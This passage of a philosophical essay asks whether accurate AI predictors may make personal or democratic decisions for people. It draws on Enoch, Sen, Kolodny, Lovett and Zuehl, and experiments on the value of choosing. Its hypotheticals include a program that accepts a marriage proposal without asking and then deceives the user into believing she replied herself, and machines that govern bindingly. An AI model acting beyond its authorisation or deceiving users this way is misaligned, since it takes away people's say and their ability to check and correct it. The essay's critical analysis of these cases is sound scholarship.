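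Groll's explanation is that Eleanor overrules people partly because she expects them to judge badly, even though they can judge well. Zella makes no such assumption. On this account, an app that orders Ruth's burger to save her time may be acceptable, while one that orders her a salad because its designers distrust her judgment is not. Groll admits that he has not explained why it is wrong to overrule someone who really is about to choose badly, which would require explaining why autonomy is valuable.

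### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch offers part of such an account by distinguishing two reasons for valuing autonomy. To illustrate one, he imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He understands the risk and insists. Salt is not central to who he is, but how much he puts on his dinner is up to him. Enoch calls this kind of authority sovereignty.

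The other reason is non-alienation, which means living by commitments one identifies with. Enoch compares two patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist, whose religion is central to her life and, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions. The other is afraid of needles and regards his fear as something to overcome. A doctor who gave them both transfusions would violate one of her deepest commitments but none of his.

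The two values can come apart, as these possible replies to Tiago show:

| What happens | Does the reply fit Priya's commitments? | Does Priya have the say? |
|---|---|---|
| Priya thinks it over and says yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program says yes, as she would have | Yes | No |
| Priya says yes on an impulse that goes against her convictions | No | Yes |
| The program says no, although she would have said yes | No | No |

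Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under certain conditions. Enoch argues that it can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is non-alienation (whether what happens to a person fits her deep commitments), but never when the concern is sovereignty (whether the decision is hers). Suppose two unconscious patients would both have refused treatment, but only one, a Christian Scientist, would have refused out of a deep commitment. Neither can make the decision while unconscious, but the Christian Scientist's hypothetical refusal still matters because treatment would go against that commitment.

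One objection is that hypothetical consent never helps justify an act. An ordinary unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, and that wish seems enough to justify it. Enoch replies that she might have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death, love of her family or a philosophy paper she wanted to finish. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason, what matters to the doctor is that she would have agreed.

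Enoch's distinction supports a third argument about Priya:

1. A program that acts on a correct prediction can give Priya a life that fits her commitments, but it cannot give her the say.
2. Having the say is valuable in itself.
3. Therefore, Priya loses something valuable even though the prediction was correct.

A critic could deny that sovereignty, or having the say, is valuable in itself. Enoch leaves open the possibility that it matters only because people who have it usually end up living by their own commitments. If so, a perfect predictor might make sovereignty unnecessary.

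But some people are committed to making certain decisions themselves. Enoch thinks this is true of sex, where no hypothetical consent can make up for an actual refusal. Marriage seems similar, since Priya probably wants a marriage that she agreed to herself, and the program cannot give her that by agreeing for her. Ruth may not care about ordering dinner herself, which helps explain why Priya's case seems so much worse.

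Ruth can still claim the decision for herself, as Enoch does with the salt. If she tells the app to stop ordering for her, its next order will override her decision, however well it predicts what she will eat. Before she says anything, it is harder to judge the app. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that respecting a person's will means respecting both their choices and their preferences. By that standard, the app respects Ruth's preference but bypasses her choice.

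### Two readers and one book

Many choices affect more than one person, so someone has to settle who decides what. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that this can be difficult even if everyone's preferences are known. Sen begins with private matters, such as the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Society should leave these to you, even if a majority would like you to choose differently.

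His best-known example concerns the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which was notorious for its sex scenes. In Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), the two potential readers are called Lewd and Prude, and there is one copy of the book. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it:

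| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose a machine knows both rankings perfectly and has to choose an outcome. It compares them in pairs:

- If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, it concerns only what Lewd reads. He should decide, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
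- If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
- Both of them would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

This is a cycle, so whichever outcome the machine chooses, another one beats it. The cycle comes from combining individual liberty with respect for unanimous preferences, not from counting majorities as Condorcet cycles in voting do. The machine could not remove it by learning more about Lewd and Prude.

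Sen's theorem has three conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options, and a unanimous preference must prevail. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* notes that a standard way out is to restrict the rankings the rule must handle. If Prude cared only about what he read himself, he would rather Lewd read the book than read it himself. The two would then no longer both prefer that Prude read it, and Lewd would get the book.

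The machine is supposed to know people's actual preferences, and these include preferences about what others read. Its designers could tell it to ignore those, but they would then be deciding which preferences should count.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society then chooses only among the possibilities that remain. He thought it was a mistake to treat rights as part of a collective ranking. Prude decides not to read the book, Lewd decides to read it, and there is no cycle because nobody has to rank the three outcomes collectively. For a machine, this would mean establishing who gets to make each decision before using its estimates of what people want.

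Nozick's approach has a drawback, since both Prude and Lewd would prefer Prude to read the book. They could agree that Prude will read it and Lewd won't. Sen later objected that enforcing such a contract would mean checking what Prude reads in private. Even if the machine correctly predicted that they would make the deal, it would have no right to impose it, because Prude would not actually have agreed to give up his right not to read the book.

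### How much people pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making their own decisions. This is difficult because people may keep a decision only because they expect to choose better than anyone else. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated this motive from the value of deciding itself by comparing what people demanded for giving up a decision with how much they valued the payoffs alone. If someone would give up a decision whose payoffs are worth $10 to her only for an outcome worth at least $11, she values the right to decide at $1. Most participants placed a positive value on this right.

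Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that people gave up money to control their own payoffs in a simple task, whether they stood to gain money or lose it. Overconfidence did not explain this, and participants seemed to know that keeping control was costing them money.

The experiment most relevant to a perfect predictor is in *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026). Each participant first made ten choices between pairs of lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, while a computer adjusted the top prize of the other to estimate the amount at which the participant would find the two equally good. The researchers then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between these two lotteries rather than have someone else choose. Because the participant valued both lotteries equally, choosing could not be expected to produce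 a better outcome.

The two online experiments had 1,422 participants:

| Participants | Share | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Paid nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Overall, participants were willing to pay 5 percent of the expected value to choose for themselves, or $1 for a lottery worth $20. The result was similar for the roughly half of participants whose earlier choices were highly consistent, so errors in estimating when the lotteries were equally good probably do not explain this willingness to pay. But lotteries are a narrow test, and people might pay much more to decide for themselves how to answer a marriage proposal, or much less to choose their own dinner.

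When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person choosing, the average payment fell by half, though 46.7 percent of participants still paid to choose for themselves. People may therefore be paying partly to avoid having another person choose for them.

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports experiments in which participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI system or another person. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to use algorithms less because they distrust AI than because they generally want to stay in control.

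How much people value control depends on the situation. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) report three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic decisions. They found little sign of a general dislike of algorithms. Participants considered both how much control they would keep and how much they would benefit, and the weight they gave each varied with the context. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that a preference for choosing was widespread in nine countries, but its strength differed greatly between them.

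### The case for not asking

If people's satisfaction is all that matters, there is a strong case for letting an accurate machine act without asking:

1. The best way to make a decision is the one that leaves people most satisfied, after counting the time and worry it costs them.
2. A perfect predictor gives people the same outcomes as they would have chosen.
3. Asking takes time and effort.
4. Therefore, the machine should act without asking unless people enjoy choosing enough to make up for the cost.

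Asking people to choose can take up a lot of their time. If Ruth makes 20 small decisions a day and each takes two minutes, she spends about 243 hours a year on them. Some choices also cause anxiety or regret. *The Value of Choice* (Grüner and Rohde), a large German survey experiment, found that participants were biased towards a lottery the researchers had already selected for them. On average, they would have paid to avoid making an additional choice.

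People who insist on making their own decisions can also leave others worse off. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI* gives the examples of choosing a lane to drive in and dividing up limited office space. If an AI system could coordinate everyone, a few people who ignored it might make things worse for the whole group.

The experiments on people who pay to choose do not refute this argument. A good enough machine would also predict how much each person wanted to choose. It could order Ruth's burger without asking but leave Tiago's message to Priya, because her distress at losing the decision would far outweigh the time saved. The argument therefore leads to the same conclusion that most people would reach in both cases.

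The flawed premise is that only satisfaction matters. Suppose the program accepted Tiago's proposal and then made Priya believe she had written the reply herself. She would be just as satisfied as if she had, and would have saved some time. If only satisfaction mattered, the deception would be an improvement. Anyone who thinks the deception makes things worse must believe it matters whether Priya really answered. Enoch takes this view, arguing that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, because it is autonomous.

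A defender of the argument could accept the deception in this imaginary case and say that real deceptions are wrong because people tend to discover them. This position is consistent, but it makes Priya's objection depend on how likely she is to find out.

### Delegation and replacement

People's willingness to hand over decisions supports delegation more than it supports acting without asking. The 27.1 percent of participants who paid to have someone else choose a lottery had chosen to delegate. If Ruth tells the app to order her dinner whenever she eats out, she has authorised it to do so. The app no longer has to rely on a prediction that she would agree, and it uses its predictions only to carry out her instructions.

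Delegation can leave people with more or less control. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants set prices for a firm. In one version, they could use an algorithm's recommendations and override them at any time. In another, they could let the algorithm set every price for a series of rounds, then decide again before the next series. Participants could take back control in both versions, though not during a series in the second. If the algorithm had been given permanent control of pricing without their consent, it would have replaced them.

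People can also choose how a machine should represent them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 296 people chose between an AI system that learned from their past choices and one that followed their written instructions. Someone who regrets many of her past choices might sensibly prefer to write instructions.

Many people prefer advice to delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations in which participants could use AI as an adviser or let it act for them. Those who preferred an adviser valued staying in control, while those who preferred a delegate wanted to save mental effort. People did not always do best with the kind of help they preferred.

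Keeping the final say does not guarantee real control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If a restaurant has 40 dishes and the app shows Ruth only three, she can still refuse all of them, but the app has already made most of the decision. To revoke her permission in practice, she needs to know what the app is doing, have alternatives, and keep enough experience of choosing for herself that she can notice when it serves her badly.

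Some decisions also cannot be undone. Ruth can send back a burger, but Priya cannot easily take back an acceptance that Tiago has already shared with his family. Before a program acts for her in such a matter, she needs to give it permission for that specific decision. Some legal systems allow marriage by proxy, in which someone stands in for an absent bride or groom. The proxy delivers consent that the absent person has already given, rather than guessing whether they would give it.

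People sometimes have good reasons to make a delegation hard to revoke. Omar might tell the app to refuse his dessert orders for a month, even if he insists. The app may override what he wants at the time, but it does so because he asked it to, and he gets the decision back when the month ends.

If the app's predictions were perfect, Ruth would get the same dinners whether it acted with her permission or had taken over. The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom explains why the difference could still matter. On his view, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices as they please, even if they never use it. If Ruth has delegated the decision, she can order for herself tomorrow, but if the app has replaced her, she can do so only if whoever controls it lets her.

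## Whether a machine's estimate could replace democratic decision

When Ruth lets an app order her dinner, her decision binds only her. A law binds everyone in a town, including the people who opposed it, so Ruth's permission cannot authorise a machine to make laws for her neighbours. Whether anything else could authorise it depends partly on the machine's job.

Suppose a machine estimates that 54 percent of a town's 10,000 adults support a charge for driving into the centre. The estimate could have one of these roles:

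- Informing: the council considers the estimate along with other evidence and makes its own decision.
- Acting by default: the charge takes effect after 60 days unless 1,000 residents object, in which case the town holds a vote.
- Binding: the charge takes effect, and residents have no way to overturn it.

Under the default role, silence counts as agreement. If 4,600 residents oppose the charge but only 900 hear about it in time to object, the charge goes ahead without a vote.

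### Software that votes for its owner

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal software agent. Lechterman explains that citizens would train their agents by answering surveys and sharing data, and the agents would negotiate with each other to write and approve laws, leaving politicians with less to do, or nothing. Others have tried to turn software into a politician. A chatbot called Alisa ran against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and a team in New Zealand built one called SAM with similar ambitions, but neither won office.

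In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a personal agent much like Hidalgo's. The proxy would learn a voter's views from past votes and conversations. It would need to ask the voter about a new question only if these didn't clearly indicate the voter's position. Voters could decide how often it should check its guesses with them. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, with more options than yes or no. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in one legislature.

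*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) also proposes giving each citizen an agent that votes on every bill, with the citizen deciding how much freedom it has. Lavi would keep separate procedures for basic constitutional principles, to protect them from sudden shifts in opinion. The obstacle that worries her most is that only leaders with a great deal of power could set up such a system, and it would take that power away from them.

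In all three proposals, the agents act for their owners by default, but the laws they pass bind everyone. Suppose 1,000 of the town's residents vote on the driving charge themselves and reject it by 700 to 300. The other 9,000 leave the vote to their agents, which support the charge by 5,000 to 4,000. The charge passes by 5,300 to 4,700, although most of the people who considered it opposed it. But if only those 1,000 residents had voted in a referendum, 700 people would have decided for 10,000.

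Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest trying the idea on companies first. A mutual fund pools many investors' money to buy shares, and its managers usually cast the votes that come with them, knowing little about what the investors want. Fulay and colleagues would have a language model estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that each investor *i* would approve a proposal. If *v*ᵢ is that investor's share of the fund, then

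estimated support = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

Suppose three investors own 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fund, and their probabilities of approving a proposal are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Estimated support, weighted by ownership, is 61 percent. The fund could split its votes in proportion to the estimate or cast them all for the majority.

This was a proposal for a trial. In the closest existing system, which uses no AI, some large fund managers let investors choose from a short menu of voting policies. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2 percent of eligible investors took up the offer. Fulay and colleagues see low participation as a reason to automate, but it also suggests that few investors would spend much time training a representative. Funds are also an easier test than legislation, because an investor who dislikes the system can sell, while a resident who dislikes a law usually has to obey it or move. Governments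 have mostly used such tools to inform decisions, as Taiwan did with Polis when it wrote its rules for Uber.

### Better measurement as better government

The case for giving machines a larger role starts from a view that Lechterman calls aggregative democracy:

1. Government exists to satisfy fairly the preferences of the people it governs.
2. Voting measures those preferences coarsely and rarely.
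3. A machine could measure them in more detail and all the time.
4. Therefore, a government that followed the machine's measurements would be a better government.

The second premise is easy to defend. Suppose one party in the town promises a tram line, a driving charge and a new library, and the other opposes all three. Residents vote for the party they agree with on most of these issues:

| Share of residents | Tram line | Driving charge | New library | Party they vote for |
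|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | For | For | Against | First |
| 20% | For | Against | For | First |
| 20% | Against | For | For | First |
| 40% | Against | Against | Against | Second |

Suppose a party wins a town election with 60 percent of the vote, even though 60 percent of residents oppose each of its policies. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. A machine that estimated support for each policy would reveal this opposition, which the election result does not show. But the estimate would not settle what the town should do, since the party's voters may still prefer its whole programme to none of it.

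Elections also give more weight to people who turn out. AI Frontiers points out that poorer people often vote less, and argues that equal access to proxies could give everyone a more equal say. Schneier and Sanders would even have proxies represent children, animals and future generations. A proxy for future generations is much weaker as measurement, because nobody can ask people who do not yet exist whether it has represented them correctly.

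The third premise depends on how accurately machines predict, and so far their errors have often been largest for people with unusual views. Lechterman's more basic objection, which would apply even if predictions were perfect, is that data democracy assumes people have political preferences before they take part in politics. Many democratic theorists think people work out what they want by arguing with each other in public. If so, a system that skips the argument measures preferences that people haven't finished forming.

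The first premise matters most when the machine's estimate is binding. Requiring everyone to follow it makes sense only if satisfying preferences is all, or nearly all, that matters in government. A council that treats the estimate as advice can welcome the better information whatever it thinks government is for.

### The algocrat

Lechterman tests that premise with a thought experiment about an "algocrat", a machine that would govern by its own judgments about justice and the common good instead of following public preferences. It would read everything in digital form, from Confucius and feminist criticism to patents and restaurant menus. It would have data on what citizens want, but would decide for itself which preferences deserved any weight.

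Some philosophers, called instrumentalists, think democracy is justified because it tends to produce good results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. They can object to rule by AI on the grounds that present AI is biased and easy to hack. But Lechterman argues that if engineers solved those problems and an AI governed better than a democracy, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation.

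Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals. Kings and oligarchs have more power than their subjects, which implies that they are wiser or worth more. The algocrat would actually be wiser, and it would not be a member of society or collect privileges, so no citizen would rank above any other. This defence of democracy may therefore not rule out the algocrat either.

The challenge to instrumentalists is hard to test. The town can check an estimate of support for the driving charge by holding a vote, but no vote can show whether the algocrat is right about what is just. Citizens would have to trust its judgment before they could conclude that it governed well. This is a reason to hesitate, but it does not explain what would be wrong with a machine that really did govern better.

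### Knowing best and being in charge

In his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls one common mistake the expert/boss fallacy. Ruth's doctor knows more than she does about diet, but this does not entitle him to order her to eat soup. Applied to a machine, Estlund's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A law may be forced on people only if its authority has a justification that all reasonable people could accept.
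2. Reasonable people disagree about who, or what, knows best in politics.
3. Therefore, knowing best does not by itself give anyone authority to make laws.

Estlund does not deny that some people know more. In a separate paper, he imagines systems that give extra votes to people who make better decisions, and asks how strong the requirement of democracy would remain if such systems performed far better.

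A perfectly accurate machine would make the second premise harder to defend. If its estimates had matched the results of 100 referendums to within a percentage point, it would be unreasonable to deny that it could tell how many people support a policy. But people could accept its estimate and still disagree about whether the majority should get its way on that question, or whether support for the policy should outweigh a minority's strong objections. Even an undisputed estimate would therefore not be enough to establish a right to rule.

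A machine may have a stronger claim to replace democratic decision on some issues than on others. Viehoff writes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that most theorists think many states have some authority based on coordination, consent or expertise, though not over everybody on every issue. Coordination could give a machine some authority too. If residents care much more about having one tram timetable than about which one they get, they have good reason to follow whatever timetable the machine picks, but they have no such reason to accept its answer on abortion.

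### Equal power

The philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects the aggregative view outright. Asking what can be said for democracy, Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, begins his answer "Not that it gives people what they want." He bases democracy on social equality:

1. It is objectionable for some people to stand above others in a social hierarchy, as in a caste system.
2. People with more power than others over the laws that everyone must obey stand above them in this way.
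3. Therefore, citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence the laws.

If a machine made the laws and nobody controlled it, the second premise would not apply. *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (Lovett and Zuehl 2022) makes this point with an algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that takes in a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Everyone under it is equally powerless. The paper compares the algorithm to an old constitution that later generations cannot change, written by people who are all dead. Kolodny accepts that if such a constitution is a problem, the problem lies only in its effects. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) reports that the ideal Kolodny defends means "having no other individual as master", and an algorithm is not an individual.

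With a real machine, unlike one from a deity, somebody chooses what data it uses and how it combines people's preferences, and somebody can switch it off. A company that ran the town's machine would have more power over its laws than any resident, even if it never altered an estimate. Kolodny's equality argument would therefore apply in full to that company, however accurate the machine was. It wouldn't apply to a machine that nobody could control, but such a machine may be impossible to build.

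Giving each citizen a personal agent avoids some of this, but it does not guarantee equal influence. Lechterman notes that people with more education and free time might make better use of their agents. A resident who spends an hour a week correcting her agent will get votes closer to her views than one who never opens the app.

### Making laws together

Lovett and Zuehl think that replacing a legislature with even a perfect algorithm would be a loss, because democracy lets citizens author their own political life. To the objection that no single voter controls the result of an election, they reply that people can jointly author something none of them controls, as when a couple paint their house blue together.

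In their account, joint authorship requires a joint intention. Each person aims at the group's doing something, each plans to contribute in a way that fits with the others' plans, and most are ready to do their part only if enough others will do theirs. The result must also come about because of these intentions. That gives the following argument:

1. It is valuable for people to be joint authors of the laws they share.
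2. To be joint authors, their joint intentions must bring the laws about, rather than merely match them.
3. A machine that acts on separate estimates of what each person wants does not carry out a joint intention.
4. Therefore, people ruled by such a machine miss something valuable even if its estimates are correct.

The third premise needs defending, because the residents' preferences would cause the machine to introduce the driving charge. Lovett and Zuehl say that not every kind of causation counts. If an outsider constantly arranged the world to fulfil people's joint intentions, the people might not be expressing them. A simpler reply is that if 5,400 residents each privately favour the charge but have no idea what the others think, as is common with climate action, they have no joint intention yet for the machine to carry out.

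Supplying data to a machine does not obviously count as taking part in a democratic decision. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses proposals to teach AI systems moral rules by collecting judgments from the public, and the idea that this could be a legitimate democratic procedure if everyone affected took part. But residents who answer a survey about parking in March only provide evidence about themselves. They do not decide to introduce a driving charge in May, and they may not know that their answers will lead to one.

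Anna Stilz defends a different version of self-determination. As Lovett and Zuehl explain her view, state coercion threatens people's autonomy unless it reflects their own judgments about how, and by whom, they should be governed. A machine that matched every resident's views on policy would still fail this test if they didn't want a machine to govern them, though it could pass if they did. In the IE University survey, support for replacing at least some politicians with AI ranged from 31 percent in Britain to more than 75 percent in China, so the result might differ between countries.

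Lechterman describes the related idea of non-alienation, that people should be able to see their social world as their own creation. He is unsure how much it matters, since many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Lovett and Zuehl also accept that a gravely unjust society has strong reasons to adopt the algorithm. Present democracies offer only part of the good they describe, because citizens who are badly informed or don't take part miss much of it. Still, the argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes and nobody abuses or controls it.

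### Reasons that people can check

Citizens who lose a vote can ask the winners to justify the result. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who divides democratic politics into two tracks. In the first, people raise problems and argue about them informally, in cafés, unions and newspapers. In the second, parliaments, courts and agencies turn the resulting public opinion into binding decisions and defend them in public. A shopkeeper who learns that 54 percent of residents support the driving charge knows how many people disagree with her, but the figure gives her no reason to think the charge is fair.

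Software could give reasons for its decisions, but Revel and Pénigaud reply that language models can produce plausible reasons for almost anything, and that these reasons are an unreliable guide to how a model reached its output. This part of their objection depends on a technical failing that engineers might correct, but citizens would still need to reason with each other if that is how they form their political preferences.

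They also argue that everyone must be able to see how power changes hands, and that each person must know that everyone else can see it too. Anyone can understand a count of ballots and watch a recount. Citizens would have no good reason to rely on a machine that was impossible to check, even if it was accurate.

The town could check the machine by holding real votes on a random selection of its decisions. Suppose the machine settles 200 questions a year and misjudges what the majority wants on 20 of them. If the town votes on ten, it has about a one in three chance of finding no errors. If it votes on 40, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Reliable checking would require the town to keep holding many of the votes that the machine was supposed to replace.

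### Removing whoever speaks for the people

Leaders who claim to embody the will of the people can use that claim to silence opponents. Revel and Pénigaud argue that democracy needs a gap between the people and whoever represents them, so that nobody's version of what the people want becomes final. They also think the collective will is indeterminate. A machine with a reputation for perfect accuracy would threaten to close that gap. If 300 residents protested against the driving charge, the mayor could dismiss them by saying that the machine's estimate already took their views into account.

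The argument for contesting and removing rulers is:

1. Anyone who makes binding decisions in the people's name may be wrong, or may abuse the position.
2. People can protect themselves only if they can challenge the decisions and remove whoever makes them.
3. A binding machine would leave them no way to do either.
4. Therefore, no machine should have binding power.

Most of this argument depends on error or abuse. A perfectly accurate machine would drop the driving charge as soon as a majority turned against it, perhaps years before the next election. But the argument is still strong, because nobody could guarantee that the machine would stay accurate and honest. If the chance of someone corrupting it were 1 percent each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 percent. By then residents might have no working institutions that could remove it.

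Part of Revel and Pénigaud's argument would hold even if the machine made no errors. They say that elected officials can answer for their decisions because their principles mean something to them, whereas a language model has no moral responsibility for what it produces. They also warn of blind deference, a danger that would be greater with an accurate machine. If people believed that a machine's judgment was better than their own, nobody would seem qualified to disagree with it, and they might stop thinking of themselves as people whose claims count.

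### Losing the habit

Citizens who delegate politics may become worse at it. Schneier and Sanders call this the most basic concern about their own proposal. In AI Frontiers they cite Aristotle's view that people develop themselves by taking part in democracy, and warn that voters who accept a proxy's account of their opinions could lose any convictions of their own. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* similarly argues that citizens can act politically only if they have some control over how they form their political beliefs. Fulay and colleagues expect investors to face a similar risk.

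None of them measures the effect, and some lost skills do not matter. Schneier and Sanders observe that few people can drive a horse and buggy now. Most citizens also already leave nearly all government business to institutions they know little about. A proxy that asked its owner two good questions a week might get some people to think about politics more than they do today.

The worry is most serious for the default role, whose safeguard is that people can object. To object to the driving charge within 60 days, residents have to notice it, understand what it would do and persuade 1,000 people to sign. They would lose these abilities by leaving politics to their agents. If the machine were always right, losing them would not make the laws worse, but citizens would still be less able to govern themselves if they ever wanted to.

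The arguments bear on the three roles as follows:

| Argument | Informing | Acting by default | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurement | Supports it | Supports it for frequent, minor questions | Supports it only if satisfying preferences is nearly all that matters |
| Expertise is not authority | No conflict, because the council decides | Requires citizens to have approved the system | Counts against it, except perhaps for coordination |
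| Equal power | Requires everyone to see the estimates | Requires objecting to be equally easy for all | Counts against it if anyone controls the machine |
| Joint authorship | Can help, by showing people what they agree on | Weaker as fewer people take part | Leaves at most the original decision to adopt it |
| Public reasons | The council must still give them | Someone must give them before the deadline | Nobody has to give any |
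| Contest and removal | Voters can remove the council | Depends on a vote that objectors can realistically trigger | Counts against it |
| Political skill | A small risk | Threatens the safeguard itself | The greatest risk |

### Estimates as advice

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) defend using AI to inform democratic decisions. They distinguish between using AI as a source of knowledge and making it part of the decision procedure, between predictions about groups and predictions about individuals, and between predicting preferences and inferring values. As an example of the last distinction, a model might predict that most residents support the driving charge, or infer that they think it unfair to charge people who have no bus.

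Lim and Savulescu argue that such models can help policymakers screen policies for likely objections, check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and justify their proposals. A council, for example, could learn before publishing a plan that night-shift workers would probably object, and then ask some of them. Lim and Savulescu consider the usual worries about AI in policymaking legitimate, but think these uses can avoid or reduce them.

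Revel and Pénigaud want the public, as well as officials, to use machine-made accounts of public opinion. They propose "AI Reflectors", in which people privately write what they think about an open question and a language model prompts them to consider other facts and experiences. A model then summarises where the group agrees and where it cannot. Unlike a prediction, the summary starts with what people have written, and it has authority only if they recognise it as their own view.

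They compare this with citizens' assemblies, in which a few hundred randomly chosen people meet to make recommendations. Typically only about 8 to 13 percent of those invited accept, and organisers usually choose the question. A Reflector could include far more people and let them frame the problem themselves. But members of an assembly, unlike people typing separately into a computer, get to know each other and take joint responsibility for what they propose.

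Advice from a machine can also mislead the people who receive it. Interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli says political parties should not use simulated focus groups to find out how voters make sense of politics, because simulated voters lack the body language, silences and embarrassment of a real group. He thinks parties may use simulated groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. He also warns that language models are poor at imitating unusual people, who often influence how others think about politics. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns, fears that politicians will take their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, making people's picture of each other partly artificial. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that research which replaces human answers with generated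 ones could lose its connection to the people it describes.

An advisory estimate can become binding in practice without any change in the law. If the council followed the machine on 200 decisions in a row, a councillor who wanted to depart from it on the next would have to explain why she was ignoring the people. The council could resist this by publishing its own reasons for every decision, including those that agree with the estimate, and by regularly asking residents directly.
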